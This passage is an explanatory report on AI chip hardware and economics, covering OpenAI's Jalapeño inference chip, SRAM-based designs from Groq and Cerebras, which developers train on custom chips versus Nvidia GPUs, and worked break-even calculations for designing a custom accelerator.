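OpenAI designed Jalapeño from scratch, with an emphasis on memory. The chip's HBM4 delivers 15.4 TB a second, nearly twice the speed of the TPU 8i's memory. The table compares how many operations each chip can perform in the time it takes to read one 4-bit number. A lower figure means less of the chip's arithmetic hardware sits idle during decode. Rubin's memory speed comes from HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*.

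| Chip | Memory speed | Peak arithmetic at 4 bits | Operations per 4-bit number read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPU 8t | 6.5 TB/s | 12.6 petaFLOPS | 965 |
| Rubin | 22 TB/s | 35 petaFLOPS | 795 |
| TPU 8i | 8.6 TB/s | 10.1 petaFLOPS | 587 |
| Jalapeño | 15.4 TB/s | 13.4 petaFLOPS | 435 |

The ratio describes a chip only in theory. Much of Jalapeño's design aims to reach its theoretical speed with small batches. It divides its cores and HBM into slices, and each slice of cores has a short, direct path to its own slice of memory. The software places parameters and caches so that the cores rarely need data from another slice, and a dedicated network carries the remaining exchanges. In a GPU, every memory access passes through a more complicated system. Shan and colleagues explain that the resulting delays are easy to hide in a large batch but hard to hide in a small one.

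OpenAI and Google disagree about whether to run prefill and decode on separate chips. Google has for years used different groups of TPUs for the two phases when serving Gemini, passing the KV cache between them. This stops long prompts from holding up other users' answers and lets each group have its own settings. OpenAI runs both phases on the same Jalapeño chips. The ratio of prefill to decode has shifted as people moved from chatbots to reasoning models and then to agents, and a company that buys separate chips for each phase has to guess that ratio in advance.

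In OpenAI's August 2026 results, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Blackwell when each system ran at its most efficient, and it completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. Its advantage was greatest at high speeds per user. When both served DeepSeek R1 at the Blackwell system's top speed of 169 tokens a second, Jalapeño processed about 104 times as many tokens per kilowatt.

Part of Jalapeño's advantage over Blackwell comes from N3P and HBM4 rather than OpenAI's architecture, because Blackwell uses an older process family and older memory. Rubin, which also has both, is a fairer comparison. Shan and colleagues find that Jalapeño still produces more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in the early results Nvidia published in July, even though the Rubin systems used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not.

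OpenAI supplied all the Jalapeño numbers, although SemiAnalysis staff watched the runs in its laboratory. The test consisted of single questions with moderately long prompts. Shan and colleagues expect long agent sessions to be harder, and they have not yet seen Jalapeño run them. The evidence for a large gain at high speed per user is good, but the size of the lead over Rubin is much less certain.

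### Groq and Cerebras: keeping the model on the chip

Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, tried to avoid HBM by keeping the whole model in SRAM. A first-generation Groq chip reads its SRAM at about 80 TB a second, more than nine times the speed of the TPU 8i's HBM, but it has only about 230 MB of SRAM. Patel and Singh report that serving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 576 Groq chips in nine racks. These produce roughly 300 tokens a second for each user, about ten times as many as Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022.

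Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole wafer. The chip has 44 GB of SRAM, which it can read at 21 petabytes a second, so the 35 GB model from the example would fit on one. That leaves about 9 GB for caches, enough for only six users with 8,000-token conversations.

Ma and Patterson conclude that SRAM-only designs are insufficient for large language models, and note that both companies later had to add external memory. Customers still pay for the speed. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 MW of Cerebras capacity in a deal worth over $10 billion, and in February it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*). Shan and colleagues saw a demonstration of what appears to be the same model running on Jalapeño at 1.2 milliseconds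 a token, or about 830 tokens a second. If that holds in service, a chip with ordinary HBM can come close to the speed of a whole wafer of SRAM.

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 in a deal reported at about $20 billion, and it uses the chips alongside its GPUs. The new Groq 3 chip has 500 MB of SRAM that it can read at 150 TB a second. Counterpoint Research puts its peak at 1.2 petaFLOPS on 8-bit numbers, or about eight operations for each number it reads. A rack of 256 chips has 128 GB of SRAM, so holding all of Kimi K2.5 would take just over four racks.

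In Nvidia's arrangement, Rubin GPUs handle prefill and the attention part of decode, which needs the caches, while the Groq chips run the layers that hold most of the parameters. Nvidia has also announced Rubin CPX, which, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, is meant for prefill and uses GDDR, the memory found in gaming graphics cards, instead of HBM.

### Why inference is easier to specialise for

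A finished model's structure is fixed, so engineers know exactly what calculations the chip will have to perform. Knowing this can help them make the chip much more efficient. Ironwood multiplies with a grid of 256 × 256 cells, but the attention layers of Llama 3 8B use blocks 128 numbers wide, so at least half the grid does nothing useful in those multiplications. A company that designs both the model and the chip can pick dimensions that fit. But during training, researchers keep trying new structures, so a chip designed for this year's model may suit the next one badly.

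Models also stay in service for a long time. TechInsights points out that a business that builds its software around one of OpenAI's models usually keeps using that model. This makes hand-tuning the code worthwhile. OpenAI's engineers write Jalapeño's core routines almost at the level of individual machine instructions, and some run to about 3,000 lines.

A chip specialised for inference can still run more than one model well. Within two months, OpenAI got three open models outside its original plans running well on Jalapeño, with AI writing much of the code. Shan and colleagues therefore call Jalapeño a general inference chip.

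Serving also needs far fewer chips to work together than training, where the 64,300 chips in the earlier example had to act as one machine. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits fits on just four of Google's small TPU v5e inference chips. A group that small has little room for KV caches, so it can serve few users at once and leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle. A larger group does better, but the useful limit is usually between 8 and 32 chips. Larger models need larger groups, but even Jalapeño's biggest reported test configuration split its model across only 32 chips. A company can therefore start with one working rack and add copies.

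Small groups also limit the damage from failures. If an operator runs 1,000 copies of a model on eight chips each, a dead chip takes out one copy, or 0.1% of capacity, and some users have to resend their requests. The same failure would stop a training run on all 8,000 chips. Chips that silently give wrong answers also do less harm than in training, because they spoil some replies but don't corrupt the model. Ma and Patterson suggest keeping spare chips next to working ones, and Google's pods, with 1,024 active chips out of 1,152, appear to leave room for this. Ma and Patterson also suggest that when a message between chips arrives late, the system could use an old result instead. This might speed up answers with little loss of quality, but they present it as a research idea and don't test it.

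The last advantage is volume. Designing a chip costs the same whether a company builds a thousand or a million, and popular models need chips around the clock. OpenAI has no plans to sell its Jalapeño chip because it expects to need every one itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

### Could inference use older chips?

If decode leaves more than 90% of the arithmetic idle, there is some case for making the chip on an older, cheaper process. Nvidia's H200 GPU has the same arithmetic speed and 700-watt rating as the H100 but faster memory, at 4.8 TB a second instead of 3.35. The faster memory alone raises the limit on decode speed by 43%, with no change of process.

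The first problem with reducing a chip's arithmetic is that prefill slows down. Take a request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, served by the TPU 8i in the example with 128 users in the batch. At peak speed, prefill takes 0.11 seconds of the chip's time, and the request's share of decode takes 0.18. With half the arithmetic and the same memory, prefill would take 0.22 seconds and the total would rise from 0.30 to 0.41, so the operator would need about 38% more chips to serve the same traffic. With a tenth of the arithmetic, the operator would need more than four times as many.

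Those extra chips would need HBM, which is already scarce. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency finding that the shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. Ma and Patterson add that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. Using chips that each do less arithmetic therefore means spending more on HBM, the scarcest component.

When requests repeat the same text, the software can keep the KV cache for that text instead of running prefill again. An agent, for example, may send the same long instructions hundreds of times. With enough reuse, decode takes up nearly all of the chip's time, which strengthens the case for an older manufacturing process.

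But an older process uses more energy for each operation and for moving data around the chip. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI judges a chip by tokens per watt, because it has more trouble finding power for its data centres than finding money or floor space.

Cheaper memory is a poor substitute for HBM because it moves less data per watt. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, HBM4 delivers about 41 GB a second per watt, compared with 17 for LPDDR5, the type used in phones, and 4 for the DDR5 in ordinary servers. Qualcomm, an American company best known for phone chips, has nevertheless chosen LPDDR for its AI200 inference card, which holds 768 GB. Qualcomm is betting that capacity will matter more than speed.

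But a newer logic process can save only part of the power, because it does little to reduce what the memory draws. At 41 GB a second per watt, Jalapeño's memory would draw about 375 watts when reading at full speed, a little over half the chip's 700-watt rating. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the newest process matters less for decode than for training, which relies mostly on the arithmetic units.

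Groq 3 is the clearest example of a new inference chip that isn't made on a 3nm process. 3DTested (2026) reports that Samsung makes it on a 4nm process. It can use an older process partly because it has no HBM and does only some of the work of running a model. TSMC still makes the Rubin GPUs that do the rest.

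## Are custom chips really confined to inference?

Google trains its Gemini models on custom chips and Anthropic trains Claude partly on them, and these are two of the strongest model families. Journalists and analysts often say that Nvidia's GPUs train AI models and custom chips run them. Tom's Hardware describes Meta's chips this way, and The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) refers to Nvidia's "near-lock" on training chips. That description does fit Meta's and Microsoft's largest models.

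### Developers that train on custom chips

Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, uses TPUs for both training and inference. Google also owns Nvidia GPUs, many of which it rents to cloud customers.

Anthropic has no chip of its own in service, but it uses other companies' custom chips. Anthropic (2026) says it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and matches each workload to the chip that suits it best. In April 2026 it reported using more than a million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude", about twice as many as six months earlier. It also committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud, under a deal covering Trainium chips up to the fourth generation. Several gigawatts of TPU capacity should follow from 2027.

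Anthropic doesn't say how many of the million chips train Claude and how many serve it. It calls Amazon its primary training partner, but Amazon also rents out Nvidia GPUs, so Trainium may not do most of the training. Trainium's name doesn't prove that the chips are mainly used for training either. In *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) expected most Trainium2 chips to go into systems of 64 because Anthropic needed groups that large for inference.

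Amazon trained one of its own models, Nova Pro, on a mixture of Trainium and Nvidia chips, according to *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, published the paper, which audits training hardware.

### Developers that train mainly on Nvidia's chips

Meta still trains its largest models on Nvidia GPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's training cluster in Ohio, whose first phase trained the Muse family, including the frontier Muse Wonder models. The cluster has hundreds of thousands of GPUs from two generations of Nvidia hardware. Meta will soon add Rubin systems and plans to expand the cluster to about a million GPUs.

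Meta does train some models on its own chips, though. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes that chip as Meta's first for training, optimised for the ranking and recommendation models that choose which posts and videos people see. These models store most of their parameters, sometimes more than 99%, in huge lookup tables spread across many chips. The main limit on training them is how fast the chips can exchange data, whereas a language model needs far more arithmetic. The MTIA 300 therefore has network hardware inside the chip package and 16 separate engines that handle the exchanges. When these engines are busy, the main calculations slow down by less than 0.5%. The chips work in groups of hundreds, far smaller than Prometheus.

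Meta has cancelled a chip for both training and inference, code-named Olympus, that it had planned for 2028 or 2029, according to 杨's September 2026 report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*. Yee Jiun Song, a vice-president of engineering at Meta, gave cost as a main reason. Meta's next chip, the MTIA 450 (Arke), is due in 2027 and is meant to reduce the cost of inference, as Abdullahi (2026) also reports in *Meta’s New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027*.

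Meta could still move some frontier training off Nvidia without designing a training chip. Google's TPUs can train large models, and they now run in Meta's data centres, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

Microsoft follows the same pattern as Meta. It pre-trained MAI-Base-2, one of its in-house models, in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Its first accelerator, the Maia 100, never ran production AI services at scale, Tom's Hardware reports. The Maia 200 now runs OpenAI's models, Microsoft's own and several open ones. Microsoft said in October 2026 that Maia chips would become the main hardware for inference across its products from 2027, and it plans to install several gigawatts of them.

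OpenAI is harder to classify. Its first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) doubts that the 4-bit format behind its headline speed is precise enough for training. At 8 bits, Jalapeño peaks at 3.4 quadrillion operations a second, a quarter of its 4-bit speed. That alone wouldn't rule out training, because Amazon offers Trainium3 for training as well, and that chip reaches only 2.5 quadrillion at 8 bits. But Jalapeño's largest system has only about a fifth as many chips as a TPU 8t superpod.

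OpenAI doesn't disclose which chips its models train on. Ríos and colleagues found public links between the company and Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, but nothing that matches a particular model to particular hardware. Amazon has confirmed a deal to supply OpenAI with 2 GW of Trainium capacity, which OpenAI could use for training or inference.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, built its Colossus training cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, from Nvidia GPUs. Another of Elon Musk's companies did try to make a training chip. Tesla spent years on a system called Dojo, then disbanded the team in August 2025. By May 2026 it was concentrating on inference chips and relying on Nvidia hardware for training, according to Tom's Hardware.

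| Developer | Trains its largest models on | Runs models on | Work its own chips do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | TPUs | TPUs | Training and inference |
| Anthropic | Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, in undisclosed proportions | The same three | None in service |
| Amazon | Trainium and Nvidia GPUs (Nova Pro) | Trainium, among others | Training and inference |
| Meta | Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia GPUs and MTIA | Inference, and training of recommendation models |
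| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia GPUs and Maia | Inference |
| OpenAI | Undisclosed; public links to Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium | Nvidia GPUs and Cerebras, with Jalapeño due by the end of 2026 | Inference |
| xAI | Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia GPUs | None in service |

### How much computing power each designer supplies

Some AI chips are many times faster than others, so a simple count would be misleading. Epoch AI converts chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplying by the number delivered. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of a million Ironwood TPUs, which count as 2.3 million H100s because each can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100.

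Chip companies rarely publish sales figures, so Epoch AI estimates them. For Nvidia, it divides AI hardware revenue by the estimated price of each GPU. For TPUs, it divides its estimate of what Google pays Broadcom by an estimated price per chip. Amazon has disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it has deployed, and Epoch AI combines this with data on large data centres.

On these estimates, chips designed by Nvidia provided about 65% of the world's cumulative AI computing power at the end of 2025, and chips designed by Google provided about 18%. Google also held more AI computing power than any other company, about three-quarters of it in TPUs. It had not yet begun selling TPUs directly to outside customers. If it owned nearly all of them, it held about 24% of the world's AI computing power (18% divided by three-quarters), of which about 6 percentage points came from other companies' chips.

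In most of Epoch AI's ranges, the top is about twice the bottom, and Epoch AI is least sure about Trainium. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China, while Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. Epoch AI leaves Meta's and Microsoft's chips out of its count, but says these companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

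An error of that size wouldn't change the ranking of Nvidia and Google. The estimates can't show how companies use the chips, because Google could use an installed TPU to pre-train a model one month and to answer questions the next.

Nobody publishes a breakdown of compute by chip and task, and it can't be worked out from the totals. Deloitte, a consulting firm, projected that inference would take two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. Even if that were exactly right and Nvidia's share were still 65%, other designers' chips, with the remaining 35%, could be doing all of the training, none of it, or any share in between.

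### What the Hugging Face audit found

Another approach is to look at which chips individual models were trained on. Ríos and colleagues took the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in early May 2026 and used software to search each model's page, code repository and any linked research paper for terms that point to one maker's chips, such as "CUDA" for Nvidia's or "Trainium" for Amazon's. Strong evidence could settle the question immediately. When the evidence was weaker, a language model decided.

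Of 3,876 models, 1,581 (41%) showed signs of Nvidia hardware, and more than 40% showed no sign of any maker's chips. That leaves fewer than about 2,330 models with any such signs, and at least 68% of those showed signs of Nvidia hardware.

The audit may overstate Nvidia's role in training. Model pages often include sample code for running the model on an Nvidia GPU, and that code contains the word "cuda" whichever chip trained the model. The software may have counted some of these pages as evidence of training on Nvidia chips. The audit also gave every model equal weight, whether it trained on one GPU for an afternoon or on thousands for a month.

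Claude and Gemini are outside the sample because their developers don't release them for download. Developers of closed models don't seem to disclose their training hardware any more often. Epoch AI's database of notable models gives the training hardware for only 38% of them, and Ríos and colleagues think the share whose developers reported it directly is lower.

The audit is therefore good evidence that most developers who disclose their chips use Nvidia's, and that many don't disclose them. It can't show how much frontier training happens on custom chips.

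### Why only some developers train on custom chips

Companies tend to begin with inference because serving a finished model on small groups of chips is easier for a first design. Google's first TPU, which went into its data centres in 2015, could only run finished models. The second generation, in 2017, could also train them, so Google had years of practice before it trained Gemini. Amazon likewise made an inference chip, Inferentia, before its training chip, Trainium. Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip, so its focus on inference is weak evidence of what OpenAI's later chips will do.

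Large training runs are often interrupted, even on established hardware. During Muse Wonder's training, Lee and colleagues recorded about one interruption for every 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 47,000 GPUs stops once an hour on average. Goodput in pre-training was just over 85%, well below Google's figures for Gemini. A developer that switched to its own new chip would also have to find that chip's faults during a run that might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

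Cost is another reason not to build one chip for both jobs. Song's example was a dual-purpose chip that costs about 30% more than an inference chip, which he called completely unacceptable at a scale of several gigawatts. Suppose a company needs 100 chips, 80 for inference and 20 for training, and an inference chip costs 1 unit. Using the dual-purpose chip for everything costs 130 units. Buying 80 inference chips leaves 50 units for training, or 2.5 for each of the other 20 chips. Buying Nvidia GPUs for training is therefore cheaper as long as they cost less than 2.5 times as much as an inference chip for the same amount of work. If only 10 of the 100 chips were for training, the threshold would be four times, so training features on every chip become harder to justify as the share of inference grows.

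Google needs enough chips for both training and inference to make separate TPUs for each, so it can avoid that premium. It also designs both the models and the chips. Microsoft, by contrast, uses OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's Maia 200 came out about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes that made the chip's simulations unstable.

But a developer doesn't have to design a chip to train on it. Anthropic's engineers write their own kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip, for both training and inference on Trainium. Few companies have the people to do that, and the rest usually depend on existing software.

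### CUDA and the cost of moving software

Most of that software is for Nvidia's GPUs. CUDA, the platform Nvidia introduced in 2007 for programming them, includes a compiler, tuned kernels and routines for communication between chips. Most researchers never use it directly, but write in a framework such as PyTorch, which finds a suitable kernel for each operation. Nvidia and outside developers have spent almost two decades writing fast kernels, so a researcher who tries something new on an Nvidia GPU will often find that it already runs well.

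On another chip, the same code may run slowly or not at all. Engineers then have to write the missing kernels, including those for the backward pass, and make the communication routines fast enough for thousands of chips. They also have to check the results, because chips round numbers as they add them, and two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. Ríos and colleagues cite research in which models trained on one platform performed worse on another.

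They also cite a test by Epoch AI in which GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model, scored from about 0% to 85% on the same science questions depending on which company served it. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the companies' software may differ as much as their chips. Still, the test illustrates how badly a model can run when set up wrongly.

Patel and colleagues argue that CUDA's advantage comes mainly from the millions of outside developers who contribute to it, rather than from Nvidia's own engineers. Amazon is trying to attract such developers to Trainium. In December 2025 it was open-sourcing a new PyTorch connection, its kernel compiler and its libraries, and it planned to open-source more.

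Trainium3's software can group the chip's cores so that a programmer sees several small processors or fewer large ones. Expert kernel engineers at Amazon and Anthropic prefer groups of one or two cores, while most researchers want groups of eight. Trainium3 launched with only the small groups, and Amazon didn't plan to support groups of eight until mid-2026. Anthropic could use the chip from the start, but it was much harder to persuade everyone else to use it.

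Moving software to new chips may be getting easier, since AI wrote much of the code that got unfamiliar models running on Jalapeño. But that work was for inference on finished models. Training code changes whenever researchers try a new idea, so engineers have to keep rewriting kernels. Better AI coding tools should help with this too, and they could affect Nvidia's position more than any single rival chip.

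Companies usually start with custom chips for inference, and most still pre-train their largest models on Nvidia GPUs. Google is the main exception, after a decade of work on its own chips and software. Anthropic is another, because it can write its own software for chips that Amazon and Google design. Inference chips can also contribute to training by generating rollouts for reinforcement learning.

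## When does it pay to design one's own chip?

Companies that train on Nvidia's GPUs may still want their own inference chips, because running a popular model takes so many. Designing a chip costs a large sum once, but each chip then costs less than a GPU, whose price includes Nvidia's profit.

### What Nvidia's margin costs a buyer

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying to make the products. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At an assumed price of $35,000, a GPU with that margin would cost about $8,800 to make, including memory and packaging. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and design, were about 8% of revenue, or $2,800 per GPU, leaving $23,400 in operating profit. These figures use company-wide averages, and margins vary by product.

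Nvidia spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses that quarter, spread over $115.8 billion of sales. A company that designs its own chip avoids paying most of Nvidia's profit, but it must spread the design cost over far fewer chips.

### The break-even calculation

The number of chips a company needs before its own design pays off is:

chips needed = fixed cost ÷ saving per chip

Suppose the fixed cost is $500 million, a merchant chip costs $35,000 and a custom chip with the same output costs $15,000. Each custom chip saves $20,000, so the company breaks even at 25,000 chips.

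If the custom chip does only 60% of a merchant chip's work, it replaces $21,000 worth of merchant chip and saves $6,000. The company then needs about 83,000 custom chips, which do the work of 50,000 merchant ones. If the custom chip does less than 43% of the work, it costs more per unit of output than a merchant chip, and the company loses money however many it makes.

The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

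| Assumptions | Saving per custom chip | Custom chips needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal output | $20,000 | 25,000 |
| 80% of the output | $13,000 | 38,000 |
| 60% of the output | $6,000 | 83,000 |
| 60%, and the fixed cost is $1 billion | $6,000 | 167,000 |
| 60%, and Nvidia cuts its price by 10% | $3,900 | 128,000 |
| 60%, and each chip of either kind needs $8,000 of other equipment | $2,800 | 179,000 |
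| 40% of the output | Loss of $1,000 | Never breaks even |

The other equipment matters because replacing three merchant chips takes five of the weaker custom chips, and each chip needs its share of servers, networking and building space.

OpenAI's next goal for Jalapeño is 100 MW, according to Shan and colleagues. A rack of 128 chips and its host rack together draw about 160 kW, so 100 MW would power around 80,000 chips. At the assumed prices, that is plenty to break even if Jalapeño does as much work as a merchant chip, and slightly too few if it does 60% as much. OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom covers 10 GW, or about 8 million chips at the same power per chip. At that scale, OpenAI could easily recover any of the fixed costs in the table.

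Most published estimates of the savings come from the companies that own the chips. Microsoft claims that Maia 200 delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the best hardware it already had, which means about 23% lower cost for the same work. Google claims that Ironwood's total cost is roughly 44% lower than that of Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system. Tom's Hardware reports both claims and also says that custom chips have an advantage of up to 65% for inference, but it cites no source for that figure.

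Using OpenAI's test results, Shan and colleagues find that Jalapeño and Rubin produce almost the same number of output tokens per dollar. Jalapeño should become cheaper per token once OpenAI adds speculative decoding, which Rubin was already using.

### What goes into the fixed cost

Chip designers seldom publish their budgets, so the $500 million is an assumption. A design team needs architects, engineers who lay out the circuits, and others who simulate the chip to catch mistakes before manufacturing. It also needs licenses for design software and ready-made blocks, such as the circuits that connect the chip to HBM. The foundry then needs a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. If engineers find a mistake after tape-out, the company must pay for some new masks and wait months for corrected chips.

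A company should also budget for an uncompetitive first chip. Shan and colleagues consider first-generation chips generally uncompetitive, with Jalapeño an exception. They point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on custom accelerators for much longer than OpenAI with less success, so low cost alone isn't enough. If a company needs two designs to get one good chip, its fixed cost doubles.

Software adds to the cost, and part of this cost recurs because, according to OpenAI, each new family of models still needs new kernels and its own optimisations. AI is making this work cheaper. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the versions OpenAI's experts wrote. OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5%, so engineers can test ideas before running them on real chips.

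A custom chip takes time to design and produce, and other companies' chips improve in the meantime. OpenAI says it reached tape-out in only nine months, but it still has to rely mainly on other companies' chips until late 2027, when most of Jalapeño's output is due. Shan and colleagues compared early results and found that Rubin systems do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell systems did at a similar stage. A custom chip that would have beaten Blackwell may therefore face a much stronger competitor when it arrives.

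### What the design partners sell

Tom's Hardware estimated in May 2026 that Broadcom and Marvell, another American chip company, together held about 95% of the market for design partners, leaving about 5% for MediaTek and everyone else.

Besides producing the layout, Broadcom supplies technology that would take customers years to develop, such as a way of stacking dies face to face inside a package. Packages built this way can hold more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon, compared with about 2,500 for conventional designs. In each Jalapeño rack, six trays of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switches connect the 128 accelerators, and two more trays link the rack to others.

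Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, including networking chips as well as accelerators, was $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026). That was about twice as much as two quarters earlier. The company expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026). The whole company, which also sells software, made a net profit of $13.09 billion on revenue of $29.59 billion.

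A custom chip designed with Broadcom therefore replaces Nvidia's margin with Broadcom's, which Shan and colleagues describe as lower but still high. If the $15,000 custom chip costs $8,800 to make, as the merchant chip does, the partner keeps about $6,200, a gross margin of 41%. At a 60% margin, the chip would cost $22,000, and the break-even volume for a chip with equal output would rise from 25,000 to about 38,000 chips. If the partner charged Nvidia's margin, the custom chip would save nothing.

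Marvell has worked with Amazon on Trainium and with Microsoft on Maia. It projected up to $11 billion in revenue from custom AI chips for 2026, less than Broadcom's AI chip business brings in each quarter. Tom's Hardware credits Broadcom and MediaTek, which is best known for phone processors, with helping to develop Google's Ironwood. Working with both should help Google negotiate, because it can shift work to one if the other raises its prices.

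### Bargaining power

Designing its own chip can also lower the price a company pays for other chips. Suppose a company plans to buy 150,000 GPUs at $35,000 each, and Nvidia offers a 10% discount because the company has a custom chip it could use instead. The discount saves $525 million, which covers the $500 million design cost before the company has deployed any of its own chips.

Nvidia can afford to offer discounts. It would have to cut its GPU's price to $25,000 to wipe out the saving from a custom chip that does 60% as much work. If the GPU costs $8,800 to make, Nvidia's gross margin would still be 65%. A company may therefore save more money by using a mediocre custom chip to negotiate a lower price from Nvidia than by running its models on that chip. The threat to use it has to be believable, though, so the company needs a working chip and software that runs its models well.

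Nvidia and its customers keep their prices private, so it is hard to tell how often this works. Nvidia's gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% over the past year, even as custom chips spread, so any discounts were too small or too rare to lower it. Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Discounts might explain part of that fall, but so might the cost of starting Rubin production or the rising price of HBM.

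Buyers also have less bargaining power when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell to someone else at full price. A company may then want its own design mainly to get more chips. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) lists more computing capacity among OpenAI's motives, along with lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia. A custom design gives a company another supplier to order from, but the chips still take up some of TSMC's limited capacity. Supply also constrains Broadcom. Millward's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts it could ship "significantly more" than it forecast, but that the forecast allowed for tight supplies and for whether customers' data centres would be ready.

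### Selling custom chips to other companies

By July 2026, Google was selling TPUs for use in customers' own data centres (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). By October it had more than 100 significant TPU customers, and sales of complete systems were "a meaningful contributor" to its cloud division's growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). In 2027, Oracle will become the first large cloud company other than Google to offer TPUs on its own cloud. Neither the price nor the capacity is public (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027*).

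Outside sales spread the design cost over more chips. If Google pays $15,000 for a TPU and sells it for $25,000 (both assumed prices), 50,000 sales would cover a $500 million design cost. But Google can't use the TPUs it sells. On Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call, managers said that Google's most advanced AI work gets TPUs first (Statementdog, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). They expected most of the revenue from TPU sales to come in 2027 and said the sales would reduce the cloud division's margins in the short term.

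For other companies, the option to buy TPUs weakens the case for designing their own chip. A company that buys TPUs with the same output as a GPU for $25,000 saves $10,000 on each one and pays no design cost. A $15,000 chip of its own would save only another $10,000 per chip, so the break-even point doubles from 25,000 to 50,000 chips. Smaller companies can rent TPUs instead. In May 2026, Google charged $2.70 an hour for its sixth-generation TPU, so renting 1,000 of them for a year would cost about $24 million, a twentieth of the assumed design cost.

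Software used to make TPUs harder for outsiders to adopt, because most of them write PyTorch code that runs on Nvidia's CUDA. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Meta was serving AI on TPUs with a new version of the SGLang inference software that works directly with PyTorch. Most models need no rewriting. The TPUs Google sells could therefore put more pressure on Nvidia's prices than a chip that only its designer can use.

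Amazon offers Trainium to outside customers through its cloud, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has called the chip a "multibillion-dollar business". Amazon has designed the next generation, Trainium4, to work with Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip links, so that customers can mix Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in one cluster. This makes it easier for them to try Trainium while still using Nvidia's GPUs.

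### When a chip no longer fits the models

A chip takes years to design and build, while AI models can change a great deal in a few months, so a chip may be poorly suited to current models by the time it is ready. Microsoft's Maia 100 may be an example. Tom's Hardware reports that the chip was designed more for image processing than for generative AI, which may help explain why it never ran production services at scale.

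Suppose a merchant chip stays useful for four years, but a change in model design makes a custom chip with the same output useless after two. Each custom chip then does only half as much work over its life, so it saves $2,500 instead of $20,000, and the break-even point rises from 25,000 chips to 200,000.

A company can reduce this risk by making its chip less specialised. One way is to run prefill and decode on the same chips, as OpenAI does with Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues add that Jalapeño's cores can handle small blocks of numbers efficiently, which should make the chip less sensitive to a model's exact dimensions.

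In March 2026 Meta announced four generations of its MTIA chip, with a new one roughly every six months. This schedule gives each chip less time to go out of date, but Meta has to pay for every design. At $500 million each, four designs would cost $2 billion, and Meta would need 100,000 chips in total to break even, assuming they match merchant chips. The true cost is probably lower, because later designs can reuse parts of earlier ones.

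## What does it cost to train on older chips?

The break-even calculations for custom chips assume that TSMC will make them on a current node. A developer that can't get chips made on a current node can still train large models, because a 7nm chip can do the same calculations as a 3nm one, but the developer will need more chips, electricity or time. Training on older chips becomes impossible only when the developer can't buy enough of them, power them, or keep them running together long enough to make progress.

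### What a newer node provides

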